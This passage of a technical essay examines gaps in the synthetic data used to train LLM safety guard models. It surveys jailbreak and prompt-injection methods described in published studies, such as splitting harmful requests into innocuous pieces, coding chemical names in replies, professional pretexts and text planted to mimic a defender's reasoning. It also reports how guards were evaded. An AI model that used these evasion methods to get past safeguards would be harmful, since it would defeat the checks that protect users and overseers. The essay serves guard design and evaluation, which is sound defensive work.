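Context can supply a word's meaning as well as facts. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, large models correctly interpreted more than half of the disguised drug references, so a protected model may interpret and answer a coded request that a much smaller guard model processes literally.

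The argument also gets weaker as the guard ages. A company may replace its main model while keeping the guard, or at least the guard's training data. If the generator's training ended in 2024 and the new model's in 2026, the new model will have trained on about two years of slang, scams and published research that the guard's examples can't contain. A test set written by the old generator won't reveal the problem, because it lacks the same material.

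## Attack styles that nobody gave the generator

A generator that complies with every request can still leave out a technique it could produce, because nobody asked for it. Guard makers therefore give the generator a list of attack styles, but attackers have no reason to keep to it.

### How styles enter a training set

People list techniques they know from published work and their own tests. Programs apply mechanical changes, such as encodings or swapped words. A language model writes variants from descriptions of known techniques. *JavelinGuard* (2025), which describes a low-cost guard against prompt injection and jailbreaks, combines all three methods. Its makers started from public attack datasets, altered prompts with scripts, and had a model write further attacks and human annotators write edge cases. The annotators concentrated on borderline prompts that cause false alarms in existing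 guards, so their work probably reduced the guard's false positives more than it widened its range of attacks.

How much the model contributes depends heavily on what people wrote first. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write attacks for any goal a user describes. Its makers didn't train or test it for languages other than English. It still writes some attacks in other languages because their starting list of disguises includes switching language. Without that entry, it would presumably have written very few.

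### Why combinations come easily

A short list can produce a great many combinations. IBM's team had 24 strategies and applied them one at a time or three together, which allows

24 + C(24, 3) = 24 + 2,024 = 2,048

different selections. Suppose attackers also use a 25th strategy that isn't on the list. It would add 1 + C(24, 2) = 277 selections, and the training set would contain none of them. If attackers picked three of the 25 strategies at random, 12% of their attacks would include the missing one. The set would look extremely varied by any count of combinations, but it would still be built from 24 ingredients.

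The combinations are still useful, because a guard may catch some of that 12% by recognizing the other two strategies, and because real attackers combine techniques too. But the combinations can't prepare a guard for an attack that uses the missing strategy alone.

A model asked for a new attack often recombines known ones, because the prompt usually describes known techniques and the likeliest continuation is a variation on them. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tried to get past this by having an agent rewrite the whole program that generates attacks, so that it could add components or change the order of steps. On models the search hadn't used, this raised the average success rate by 17 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. The paper's comparisons suggest that the gain came from the freedom to rewrite the program, and that combining techniques and rearranging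 steps contributed most, so much of the advantage still seems to have come from recombination.

### What real users try

Researchers can also add to the list by finding attack styles in chat logs instead of inventing them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early attempt by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other institutions. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations whose users had not been told to attack anything. From the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, they kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to label every prompt with any of those tactics it contained and to describe any others. After merging similar descriptions, they had 5,688 clusters of tactics.

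They ran the same analysis on jailbreak prompts from other sources.

| Source | Prompts | Tactic clusters | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by people | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| PAIR, an automated method | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP, an automated method | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAP, an automated method | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |
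| HH-RLHF, public safety training data | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |

Comparing 5,688 clusters with 162 is unfair to the automated methods, because the logs supplied about forty times as many prompts. The DAN collection allows a fairer comparison. Each additional prompt tends to add fewer new clusters than the one before, so a random 400 of its 666 prompts should contain at least 306 clusters on average, nearly twice as many as PAIR's 400 attacks. Clusters aren't quite the same as attack styles, since GPT-4 may have described one trick in two ways that the program failed to merge, but this would affect every row.

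The chat logs didn't come close to covering every tactic either. One collection had 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, so only about 740 of the 5,688 can have appeared in both. A third collection would probably have added many more, but a tactic that hid both the request and the reply from OpenAI's moderation tool would still never have entered the pool.

To produce new attacks, the researchers gave a model a plain harmful request and a few tactics from the pool, and asked it to rewrite the request. Against the open model Vicuna, this method found at least one successful attack per request about as often as PAIR did (93.1% compared with 94.3%). It did much better than PAIR at finding several distinct attacks on the same request. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct attacks in 30 tries, its success rate was 88.1%, compared with 59.5% for PAIR. Its successful attacks used 55 clusters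 of tactics, compared with PAIR's 27. The mined tactics roughly doubled the variety of attacks, but the model was still recombining tactics that users had already invented.

### Human and trained attackers

As recently as October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* described people as often the most effective attackers, particularly against defences that change or systems too complex for automated methods. Its tests included human attacks from a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

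For prompt injection, at least, automated attackers have since outperformed people. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a late-2025 contest where people planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants with a single attempt per scenario, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either.

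GPT-Red learns from results, so it doesn't depend on a list of attack styles in the way a prompted generator does. In each training round, it receives a goal and a place to plant text, such as one search result. It can try drafts on a defending model before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its original task. GPT-Red's reward doesn't depend on whether the attack resembles a known technique, so training can favour a style that nobody wrote down. In one attack that Wallace and colleagues call novel, GPT-Red planted text that imitated the defending model's reasoning, and the defender acted on it.

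The contest result measures attack strength more than coverage, because it counts the scenarios in which an attack worked. An attacker with a few excellent styles could therefore beat one with many mediocre ones. Wallace and colleagues made diversity a goal and trained GPT-Red against a varied population of defenders. But GPT-Red could alter only a single tool result or set of files at a time, so it was never trained to spread an attack across several tool results. OpenAI also used the attacks to train its main model, GPT-5.6. A guard might benefit just as much, but testing that would require an experiment with a guard as the defender.

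Few guard makers could afford to copy GPT-Red, but they could afford a cheaper experiment from the same paper. Wallace and colleagues gave a helpful-only model that hadn't been trained in attacks a fixed number of queries to a defending model. It succeeded more often when it could revise each draft after seeing the defender's response than when it made the same number of independent attempts. A maker who sends one prompt to a generator thousands of times is using the weaker method, because each attempt is independent.

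### Constitutional Classifiers as a worked case

Anthropic built two systems for *Constitutional Classifiers*, each with an input guard and an output guard. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and outside attackers tried to break it in a contest. A later version covered only chemical weapons and went through automated tests.

The chemical-weapons policy lists harmful subjects in plain language, from acquiring restricted chemicals to delivering a weapon, and also lists harmless ones. A helpful-only model writes requests on each subject, then writes harmful and harmless replies, and a filter removes any refusals. Augmentation translates and paraphrases these examples, changes the operator's standing instructions, applies known jailbreak techniques to the requests, and combines several of these changes.

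The team also developed an automated red-teaming pipeline, in which a helpful-only model is given a forbidden question and descriptions of known techniques and prompted to invent a new attack. The model outlines a conversation in stages and then writes out each stage, which makes the attacks longer and more complex. Successful attacks go into a pool, and later prompts include examples from it. This should raise the success rate, but it probably also narrows the range of styles, because new attacks increasingly resemble those that have already worked.

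Red-teaming attacks and the harmless examples added to balance them made up less than 2% of the training samples, so the attacks alone were probably under 1%. Most of the guard's exposure to attack styles therefore came from the list of transformations rather than from attacks the model invented.

The prototype's guards did better with this red-teaming data, but the team left it out of the later version because its harmless examples made the training set noisier. For every batch of attacks, the pipeline added a similar number of supposedly harmless questions about dangerous subjects. In preliminary experiments, these questions turned out to be too close to what the chemical-weapons policy forbids, so a guard trained on them would have seen nearly identical texts with opposite labels. The two results don't contradict each other, since the systems had different policies, but a developer can't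 assume that more red-teaming data will help.

### What the success filter throws away

At first, the pipeline kept any attack that got a harmful reply, but guards trained on the results blocked too many harmless prompts. This is one reason the team added the overlap rule described earlier, which compares the reply with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question.

There is a good argument for this rule. If an attack garbles a question so badly that even a model without safety training can't answer it usefully, letting it past the guard does no harm. Labelling the question as harmful trains the guard to react to odd formatting.

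The team doesn't report how many machine-written attacks the rule removed, but data from the contest gives a rough idea of how many human-written ones it would remove. The team replayed a random tenth of the contestants' queries on a helpful-only model, and only about 16% produced at least half the detail of a normal helpful-only answer. A filter with that threshold would discard about five out of every six. Refusals explain very little of this, because the ordinary safety-trained model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to almost as many, about 14%. The team suspects that contestants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards.

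Most of the discarded attempts would be useless, but some would be milder versions of attacks that worked. The highest-scoring contest reports mainly relied on two methods: rewriting a harmful question so that it looked innocent, and asking for very long replies that scored points through volume. The famous universal jailbreaks, which work on unguarded models while stating their harmful purpose openly, were not among the successful attacks. When a question is rewritten, a small change in wording can decide whether the reply still overlaps with the reference answer. The filter keeps only the version whose reply overlaps, although an attacker who escalates gradually may well send both.

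The rule also makes the training set depend on what one model can do at one time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of different strengths and measured how much worse the models did on science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. This is partly because stronger models can follow encodings that weaker ones can't. The filter may therefore remove attacks that will work on next year's model. A simple precaution would be to keep the rejected attacks and retest them on each new model.

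### A test on unfamiliar transformations

The automated tests of the chemical-weapons version provide the strongest evidence that a guard can generalize beyond its list. The team took ten forbidden questions and disguised them with published jailbreaks, attacks its own testers had found, and text changes such as ciphers and translation. It removed prompts that failed on a helpful-only model, then set aside 5,681 attempts whose techniques and transformations were absent from the guards' augmentation. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others were designed specifically to beat guarded systems.

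Without guards, 86% of the attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% when the guards were in place. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the second figure as 4.4%, which would be about 250 of the 5,681 attempts. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. The guards did this without any automated red-teaming data, so exposure to one set of transformations seems to have prepared them quite well for another.

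It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the second set was. The same team compiled both sets, so neither would include a technique that nobody on the team had thought of. A guard that has already trained on several ciphers may also handle a new one easily. The team chose the guards' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. This probably made little difference, since there were only two thresholds to set, but it means the attacks weren't entirely unseen.

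Guards also generally caught more attacks when they were trained with more transformations. The team used a quarter of the full training data for each of these guards, so the improvement came from variety rather than volume. Larger training sets and larger guard models helped too. The larger input guards had a smaller gap between their results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so a guard with only a few hundred million parameters may need a longer list of transformations to reach the same coverage.

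The output guard's even higher score on the unfamiliar set is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the requests were unfamiliar and the output guard never reads them. If a user asks a question in a new cipher and the main model answers in plain English, the reply is the sort of text the output guard was trained on. A fair test would need replies in forms absent from its training data, and attackers soon produced some.

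### Attacks that split or disguise the content

In further testing, people found weaknesses that the automated test had missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that got past the original design.

- Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless on their own and scatter them through a longer text. The main model then puts the pieces together and answers.
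- Output obfuscation attacks get the main model to disguise its reply, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. The reply may make sense only to someone who has read the request.

Both make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The difference between the two suggests that attackers can look for versions that reduce accuracy less. The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy will also shrink as models improve.

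Generating thousands of examples of each family and retraining the guard can't fully solve the problem of disguised replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 replies discuss food flavourings and ten of them are coded instructions for something else. If the coded replies read like the others, an output guard can't separate them, so it can only block all 10,000 or allow all 10,000. Adding more coded replies to the training set, labelled as harmful, would mainly train the guard to block harmless replies about flavourings.

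Cunningham and colleagues instead changed what the guard reads. Their exchange guard first checks the request alone, then keeps checking the reply alongside the request as the main model writes. They used the existing input guard for this, without any special training on exchanges. A substitution that looks innocent in the reply is much easier to spot next to the request that set it up. Split requests also become easier to detect once the main model starts to answer, because it often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles a cipher. The input guard had already been trained on attempts to set up coded communication, so the same training data became useful for checking exchanges.

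They then paid people to attack several versions of the system. They rated a vulnerability high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | How the guard reads the conversation | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Request and reply separately | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
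| Exchange guard | Together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage system | Together | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system | Together, plus the main model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The rate fell by more than half between the first two rows, but the counts are tiny. At the original rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they found two. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange guard would occur about a quarter of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation when the later systems are included. The three systems that read both sides together had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split that favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. These estimates treat each query as an independent try, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since a single contestant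 may send thousands.

Reading both sides of the exchange may not explain all of the improvement. The exchange guard was a larger model than the original output guard, so it cost about 50% more to run. Some of the improvement could come from having a more capable model read the replies. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The later systems had newer guard models and faced a revised contest. Testing an equally large guard on the reply alone would have separated these explanations.

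Even so, it seems right to treat some apparent gaps in training data as gaps in the guard's input. One way to tell the two apart is to give a careful human reader only the text the guard receives. If the reader can identify the harm, more or better training examples may teach the guard to do so too. Otherwise, the maker has to give the guard more context.

Attackers could still jailbreak the exchange guard, which reads both sides of the conversation. Testers found one universal jailbreak for it after 100 hours of work, compared with four for the original design at an average of 27 hours each. Expert attackers outside the contest also found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. In a test with 25 biology prompts, Zhu and colleagues found that an automated attack optimized against Anthropic's deployed guards evaded them between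 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model being protected. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead a team to overfit to a limited set of cases, but they still list automated red teaming as a possible source of better training data.

### Encoded text

Encoded text can expose either kind of gap. A guard may be able to decode the text but have been trained on too few examples to treat the encoding as suspicious, or it may be unable to decode the text at all.

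*HarmAug* tested its small guard and that guard's teacher, Llama Guard 3, on requests and replies written as numeric character codes. Both guards had performed well against several well-known automated attacks, but their AUPRC on the encoded text was below 0.5. The researchers then trained each guard further on 25 encoded pairs of harmful requests and replies, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve its earlier training. The small guard's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on encoded text and stayed above 0.8 on the ordinary test. Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly on encoded text, although it is about eighteen times larger.

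That looks like an easy repair, since 25 examples did what 100,000 synthetic requests had not. But Lee and colleagues don't make clear whether they tested the guards on encoded pairs other than the 25 used for training. With 200 training steps and batches of eight, the small guard may have been trained on each pair as many as 64 times, which is plenty to memorize them. It could also have learned to treat strings of numbers as harmful without decoding them. To rule out both possibilities, the test would need to include harmless text in the same encoding and harmful text that wasn't used in training.

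Developers sometimes train such a shortcut deliberately. Anthropic trained its input guard to block any attempt to set up a code with the main model, whatever the coded message was about. The instructions for its guards also include flagging conversations that are completely unintelligible. This rule covers ciphers that nobody has listed, because the guard only has to detect that the text is unintelligible. It also blocks people who are doing puzzles or learning about encryption. That may be acceptable for a system meant to prevent chemical weapons, but it would annoy many users of a general chatbot.

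Another option is to decode the text before judging it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four existing guards, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool, on 1,879 unsafe prompts and ten disguised versions of each. A guard built to decipher prompts blocked substantially more of the disguised ones than Llama Guard, the best of the four. Like the exchange guard, it has better information when it judges and doesn't have to learn every disguise from examples. But it still has to recognize the encoding, so either someone has to keep adding new encodings to its decoder or the decoding model has to work them out itself.

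## How gaps are measured and how much they cost

How much a coverage gap matters depends on how often attackers use the missing style and how often the guard catches it anyway. Both are hard to observe, because attackers don't report their methods and testers can only use the attacks they have. Four kinds of test give partial estimates.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
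| Count topics or styles in the generated data | How much the generator repeats itself | Whether attackers use styles it never writes |
| Leave one attack family out of training | Whether the guard generalizes from the other families | How it handles attacks unlike any of them |
| Train on synthetic data, test on real data | How well the generated examples stand in for real ones | How it handles attacks missing from the real sample |
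| Test on newly written attacks | How the guard does on prompts it can't have memorized | Why it fails |

### Counting topics and styles

The test that needs the fewest resources uses a program to group similar examples and count the groups, as in the *HarmAug* study. It doesn't involve a guard model. The counts are comparable only between samples of the same size.

The count is more informative if the sample includes real attacks. Suppose a guard maker clusters 10,000 generated requests together with 2,000 real ones, and 160 of the real ones fall in clusters with no generated requests. The generator has missed about 8% of the real sample, and somebody can read those 160 requests to see what they have in common. Like other methods based on embeddings, this will find missing harm categories more reliably than missing attack styles.

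If someone has labelled the examples by style, the Good–Turing estimate gives the share of the generator's further output that will be in styles it hasn't produced yet. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N samples include N₁ styles that occur exactly once,

share of further output in unseen styles ≈ N₁ / N.

If 500 styles each occur once in 10,000 samples, an estimated 5% of new samples from the generator will be in a style not yet seen. This is because a sample set aside at random is in effect a new draw, and exactly 500 of the 10,000 samples have a style that appears in none of the other 9,999, so the rate for new draws should also be about 5%.

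That 5% must consist of many rare styles, because a style that made up even 0.1% of the output would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. Further sampling would therefore find new styles, but only a few examples of each.

The estimate assumes independent samples from the same generator, prompt and settings. The maker should calculate it before removing near-duplicates, because removing them makes the remaining styles look rarer. Labelling also affects N₁, which falls if a labeller puts every odd example under "other" and rises if a labeller describes the same trick in two ways.

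The Good–Turing estimate depends on g(s), the generator's habits, and not on a(s), the attackers' habits, so it can't measure how many attack styles the generator never produces. A generator that rotates evenly among 20 styles will produce about 500 examples of each in 10,000 samples. No style occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is correct because further output will contain no new styles. But if attackers use 200 styles, the training set still lacks at least 180 of them. A guard maker who treated a low estimate as a sign of good coverage would therefore favor the most repetitive generator.

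The same formula is more useful on a log of real attacks. If 300 of 3,000 logged attacks each use a style that appears only once in the log, about 10% of further attacks from the same source will use styles that the log doesn't contain. Someone who builds the generator's prompt from the log can expect to miss most of those attacks. The estimate also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, since they never entered the log.

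### Leaving out an attack family

Researchers can test whether a missing style weakens a guard by removing a family of attacks from the training data and testing the guard on that family. Anthropic's test on unfamiliar transformations was a version of this. Published losses range from almost none to very large, and the difference seems to depend mostly on what remained in the training data.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the best result. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They left four families of attack out of training, one at a time: attacks that rephrase queries, optimize them mathematically, mutate them, or use a trained attacking agent. AdvGuard caught every example from three of the unseen families and 99.90%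 from the fourth, for a mean recall of 99.98%, with no false positives.

The classifier in this test doesn't read the wording of the queries, so the result may not mean that a missing family does almost no harm. AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one, then classifies the resulting network by the strength and arrangement of its links. Someone who keeps sending variations on one demand will leave a growing cluster of similar queries, whatever tool wrote them. The four families probably share this pattern, so a missing family's networks could closely resemble those the classifier was trained on. Nayan and colleagues didn't measure how much the networks differed between families.

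Detection rates differ much more between the families when the guard reads the text. On the same attacks, Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught about 96% of the rephrased queries and 93% of the mutated ones, but only 57% of the optimized ones and 35% of those from the trained agent. Whether two families are truly different therefore depends on what information the guard uses. An attack that succeeds in a single query or spreads its queries over several accounts would be a harder test for AdvGuard. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, though a separate part of AdvGuard checks the wording of single queries.

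Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a broader test at the security company Zenity. He combined 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it processed them. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. When he held out each dataset completely from training and tested on it, AUROC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

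Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, with very uneven results.

| Category tested | Correct, one dataset left out | Correct, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, tool results and other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The plain requests came from two very similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. When only one was removed, the classifier could learn from the other, but without both it missed more than half of the harmful requests. In the other two categories, removing the related datasets made little difference on average, perhaps because they had not helped much.

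This is a serious problem when the test uses synthetic data. If one generator wrote every family, the families share its vocabulary and habits, so leaving one out only tests whether the guard can generalize within that generator's work. Fomin similarly warns that when the datasets share a methodology, his test understates the loss a guard would show in deployment.

Missing harmless data also leads classifiers to flag harmless text. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of a sample of emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of a different sample when it didn't. One likely cause is that 11 of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the dataset. Another classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Developers of a guard model create the same shortcut if a generator writes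 all their harmful examples and the harmless ones come from user logs. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026), by contrast, is evidence that a coverage gap can make little difference. Its defence adjusts some of the protected model's attention heads so that the model itself rejects attacks. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding jailbreaks written by people and strings found by automatic optimization raised this to 96.6%. The average may include plain requests as well as disguised ones, which would make the missing attack families look less important than they were. But a loss this small is plausible for a defence that can use everything a large chat model has already learned about harm, whereas a separate guard with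 a few hundred million parameters has less to draw on.

### Synthetic training and real tests

A more practical test for someone building a guard model is to train it on generated examples and measure its performance on real, human-labelled traffic, as Lakara and colleagues did.

Trained on a single pass of the generator, their off-topic guard scored a macro F1 of 0.45 on 200 real queries, of which 46 were off-topic. A guard that called every query safe would have scored about 0.44, so the generated examples taught the guard almost nothing that carried over to real users. The improved generator prompt helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each of the 46 off-topic queries is worth about two points of recall. The prompt-injection guard, also trained on single-pass data, scored 0.86, compared with 0.45 for calling everything safe. The same generator can therefore leave a much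 larger gap in one task than in another.

Deshpande and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly, changing only the source of the faulty examples between classifiers. On toxicity, the concept most relevant to guards, their AUROC scores mean that the classifier ranked a harmless text above a toxic one in 7.4% of pairs after training on the original examples, and in 16.4% after training on prompted ones. This increase may be the closest thing to a measure of how much a coverage gap harms a classifier, but it's probably too high. The original examples came from the same collections as the test examples, so the two sets were similar in length, format and subject. Human-written training examples from a different source would have lost some of that advantage. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of refusals, because no helpful-only model wrote a third set.

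In the hate-speech experiments by Li and colleagues, several large language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, didn't consistently beat two much simpler methods: translating real posts into another language and back, and rewording them with a small paraphrasing model. Safety training may be one reason. Another may be that both simple methods start from a real toxic post, which already contains most of the harmful content.

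*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* found that chatbots responded very similarly to real forum posts and uncensored rewrites. This is more reassuring, but it doesn't show what a guard would learn from the texts. The comparison also excluded rewrites that were no longer harmful.

### Ten public guards and 145 new prompts

Real test sets contain only attacks that somebody has already collected, and guard makers may have trained on the same collections. Testers can avoid both problems by writing new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study.

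| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young concludes that high scores on public benchmarks may reflect overfitting and that buyers should judge guards by how well they generalize. The drop for Qwen3Guard is large enough to take seriously, but several factors besides a coverage gap could have contributed to it.

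The two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through gets a much better score on the public set. (The exact number is uncertain. The rows of Young's table of sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but its total is 510. The accuracy figures fit 510, so the mistake is probably in the description of the sources.)

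The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the guards did on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so the harmless prompts don't explain its drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half in both sets. It had no measurable drop, but its detection rate was already low on the public prompts, and it gave the wrong result on a third of the harmless ones. Some of its errors came from answering the prompt instead of classifying it, which Young found in 11.1% of its responses.

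The new prompts may also be harder, or mislabelled. Most of them put a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. The published examples from categories that Young counts as harmful include a plea for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals never to mix. Many guards would be right to allow both under their own policies. The close agreement between the people who labelled the prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) means only that they applied Young's definition consistently.

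Labeling errors alone probably can't explain the result, though. Even if half of the 135 prompts labeled harmful were actually harmless and Qwen3Guard correctly allowed them all, it would have caught at most about 73% of the rest, well below its 90% on public prompts.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. Averaged over all the guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on plain requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, about 55% on public jailbreaks, and between 77% and 97% on the five new categories that Young lists. Fomin found a similar pattern for Llama Guard, which caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks, all from public datasets. A well-disguised attack can defeat a guard even if the disguise is years old. To separate novelty from difficulty, Young would have needed the same requests with and without the professional pretext, or new prompts in old styles.

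Contamination could also distort the comparison. The public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so the makers of every guard could have trained on them. If they did, the 91.0% is too high, which accounts for part of the drop. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that its author may have favoured prompts expected to succeed.

These results provide little evidence about generators. The ten guards differ in size, policy, underlying model and training data, and Young didn't vary any of these separately. A drop like Qwen3Guard's could occur because a generator refused to write professional pretexts, because nobody asked it to write them, or because the training set was written entirely by people who hadn't thought of them.

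How much this gap raises a guard's overall miss rate depends on how common such attacks are. Suppose a guard catches 90% of ordinary attacks but only a third of attacks that use a professional pretext. If pretexts make up a tenth of all attacks, the guard misses about 16% overall instead of 10%. If they make up half, it misses about 38%. Young's 145 prompts don't show how common pretexts are, because they aren't a sample of what attackers send.

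*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) checked its labels more carefully. It used language models to write new harmful comments in the roles of various personas, then asked people to tell these from harmless comments. Individual annotators were right 88.8% of the time and the majority vote 96% of the time, so few of the labels are open to much dispute. Four existing detectors missed different parts of the set. But a test written by a language model, unlike Young's prompts, can share the training data's blind spots.

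### An experiment that would isolate the generator

Lee and colleagues' comparison of six generators comes closest of these studies to testing the generator itself, but its design suppressed most refusals and relied on public benchmarks. A better experiment would let the generators refuse and use attacks that none of the training data could have covered.

A study of these gaps would compare training examples from three sources: a refusal-trained model, a helpful-only model and people. The two models should share the same base model and instruction-following training, and differ only in whether they learned to avoid harm. AI companies that keep helpful-only versions of their models could do this most easily. An outside team could take an open base model and train it both ways.

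All three sources would work from the same written policy. Each would write harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because otherwise the guard could learn to recognize the author. Labellers would judge every example without knowing its source. The researchers would then train the same guard several times on each set, because runs on identical data can differ by as much as runs on data from different generators.

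Training sets can match in the number of requests or in the number of usable examples, and the experiment needs both comparisons. If each model gets 10,000 requests, the refusal-trained one will deliver fewer examples, so the comparison includes the effect of having less data. If the researchers cut every set to the same number of usable examples, the comparison shows whether the examples themselves are worse. The human-written set belongs only in the second comparison, because people are too slow and expensive to be given 10,000 requests.

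The people who write the test attacks should not have seen any of the training examples, the generator prompts or the list of styles, and they should come from a different group than the people who wrote the human training set. Otherwise, the human set would have the same advantage that the original examples had in the study by Deshpande and colleagues. To keep the attacks from favouring one guard, the attackers could work against a system protected by an unrelated guard, and the researchers could replay every attempt against all the guards being compared. Labellers would again decide which attempts broke the policy. Each guard's threshold should be set to give the same false-positive rate on real harmless traffic, say 1%, since any guard can raise its recall by blocking more.

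The pattern of results would then point to a cause.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only data wins with equal requests but ties with equal examples | Refusals mainly reduce the quantity of data |
| Helpful-only data wins even with equal examples | Refusals remove or soften particular kinds of attack |
| The two models tie and the human data wins | The models share gaps in knowledge or imagination |
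| All three tie | The guard generalizes well, or the attacks were too easy |

If the human data performed best, a fourth training set, written by the helpful-only model with a long list of attack styles in its prompt, would help explain why. If the list closed most of the gap, that would mean the model can write the missing styles but leaves them out unless the prompt lists them.

The experiment would need many attackers. Suppose the researchers want to detect a five-point difference in recall between two guards that disagree on 15% of the attacks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the usual formula for paired comparisons gives about 470 attacks. But one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. If each person writes 20 attacks with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number nearly triples, to about 1,400 attacks from 70 people.

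Even that would only settle the overall comparison. A style that made up 2% of the attacks would appear about 28 times, too few to measure a modest difference in how well the guards catch it. The researchers would have to ask some of the attackers for unusual methods and analyse those attacks separately, because mixing them with the rest would make rare styles look more common than they are.

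## Ways to fill the gaps and what each leaves open

Most guard makers won't run such an experiment before they release a guard, so they have to choose remedies on weaker evidence. A remedy only helps if it addresses the cause of the gap. Removing refusals won't help cover a scam that is missing from the generator's training data, and a longer list of attack styles helps little if the generator refuses to write half of them.

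### More generators

If one model refuses a request or keeps repeating itself, another may not. Ming and colleagues used three models to write Sangfor's training data, partly because a single model refused too many requests. Ant Group took this idea much further in *SingGuard-NSFA*, which uses 74 generators to write a first round of examples. For each risk definition, the pipeline then picks at most one harmful example from each generator as a seed for further examples. It keeps about 1,000 of the new examples per definition, balanced across the generators.

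Many of the 74 models are related. Thirty are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and many are successive releases of the same model. Only two, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, come from outside China. The two models that check the labels are also Qwen models, and so is the model that Ant Group fine-tuned to make the guard. If Qwen models share a blind spot, it could affect much of the writing, the label checking and the guard.

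A simple model shows why shared omissions matter. Suppose that a share c of attack styles is missing from every model's output, and that each model independently misses any other style with probability m. Together, K generators then miss a share

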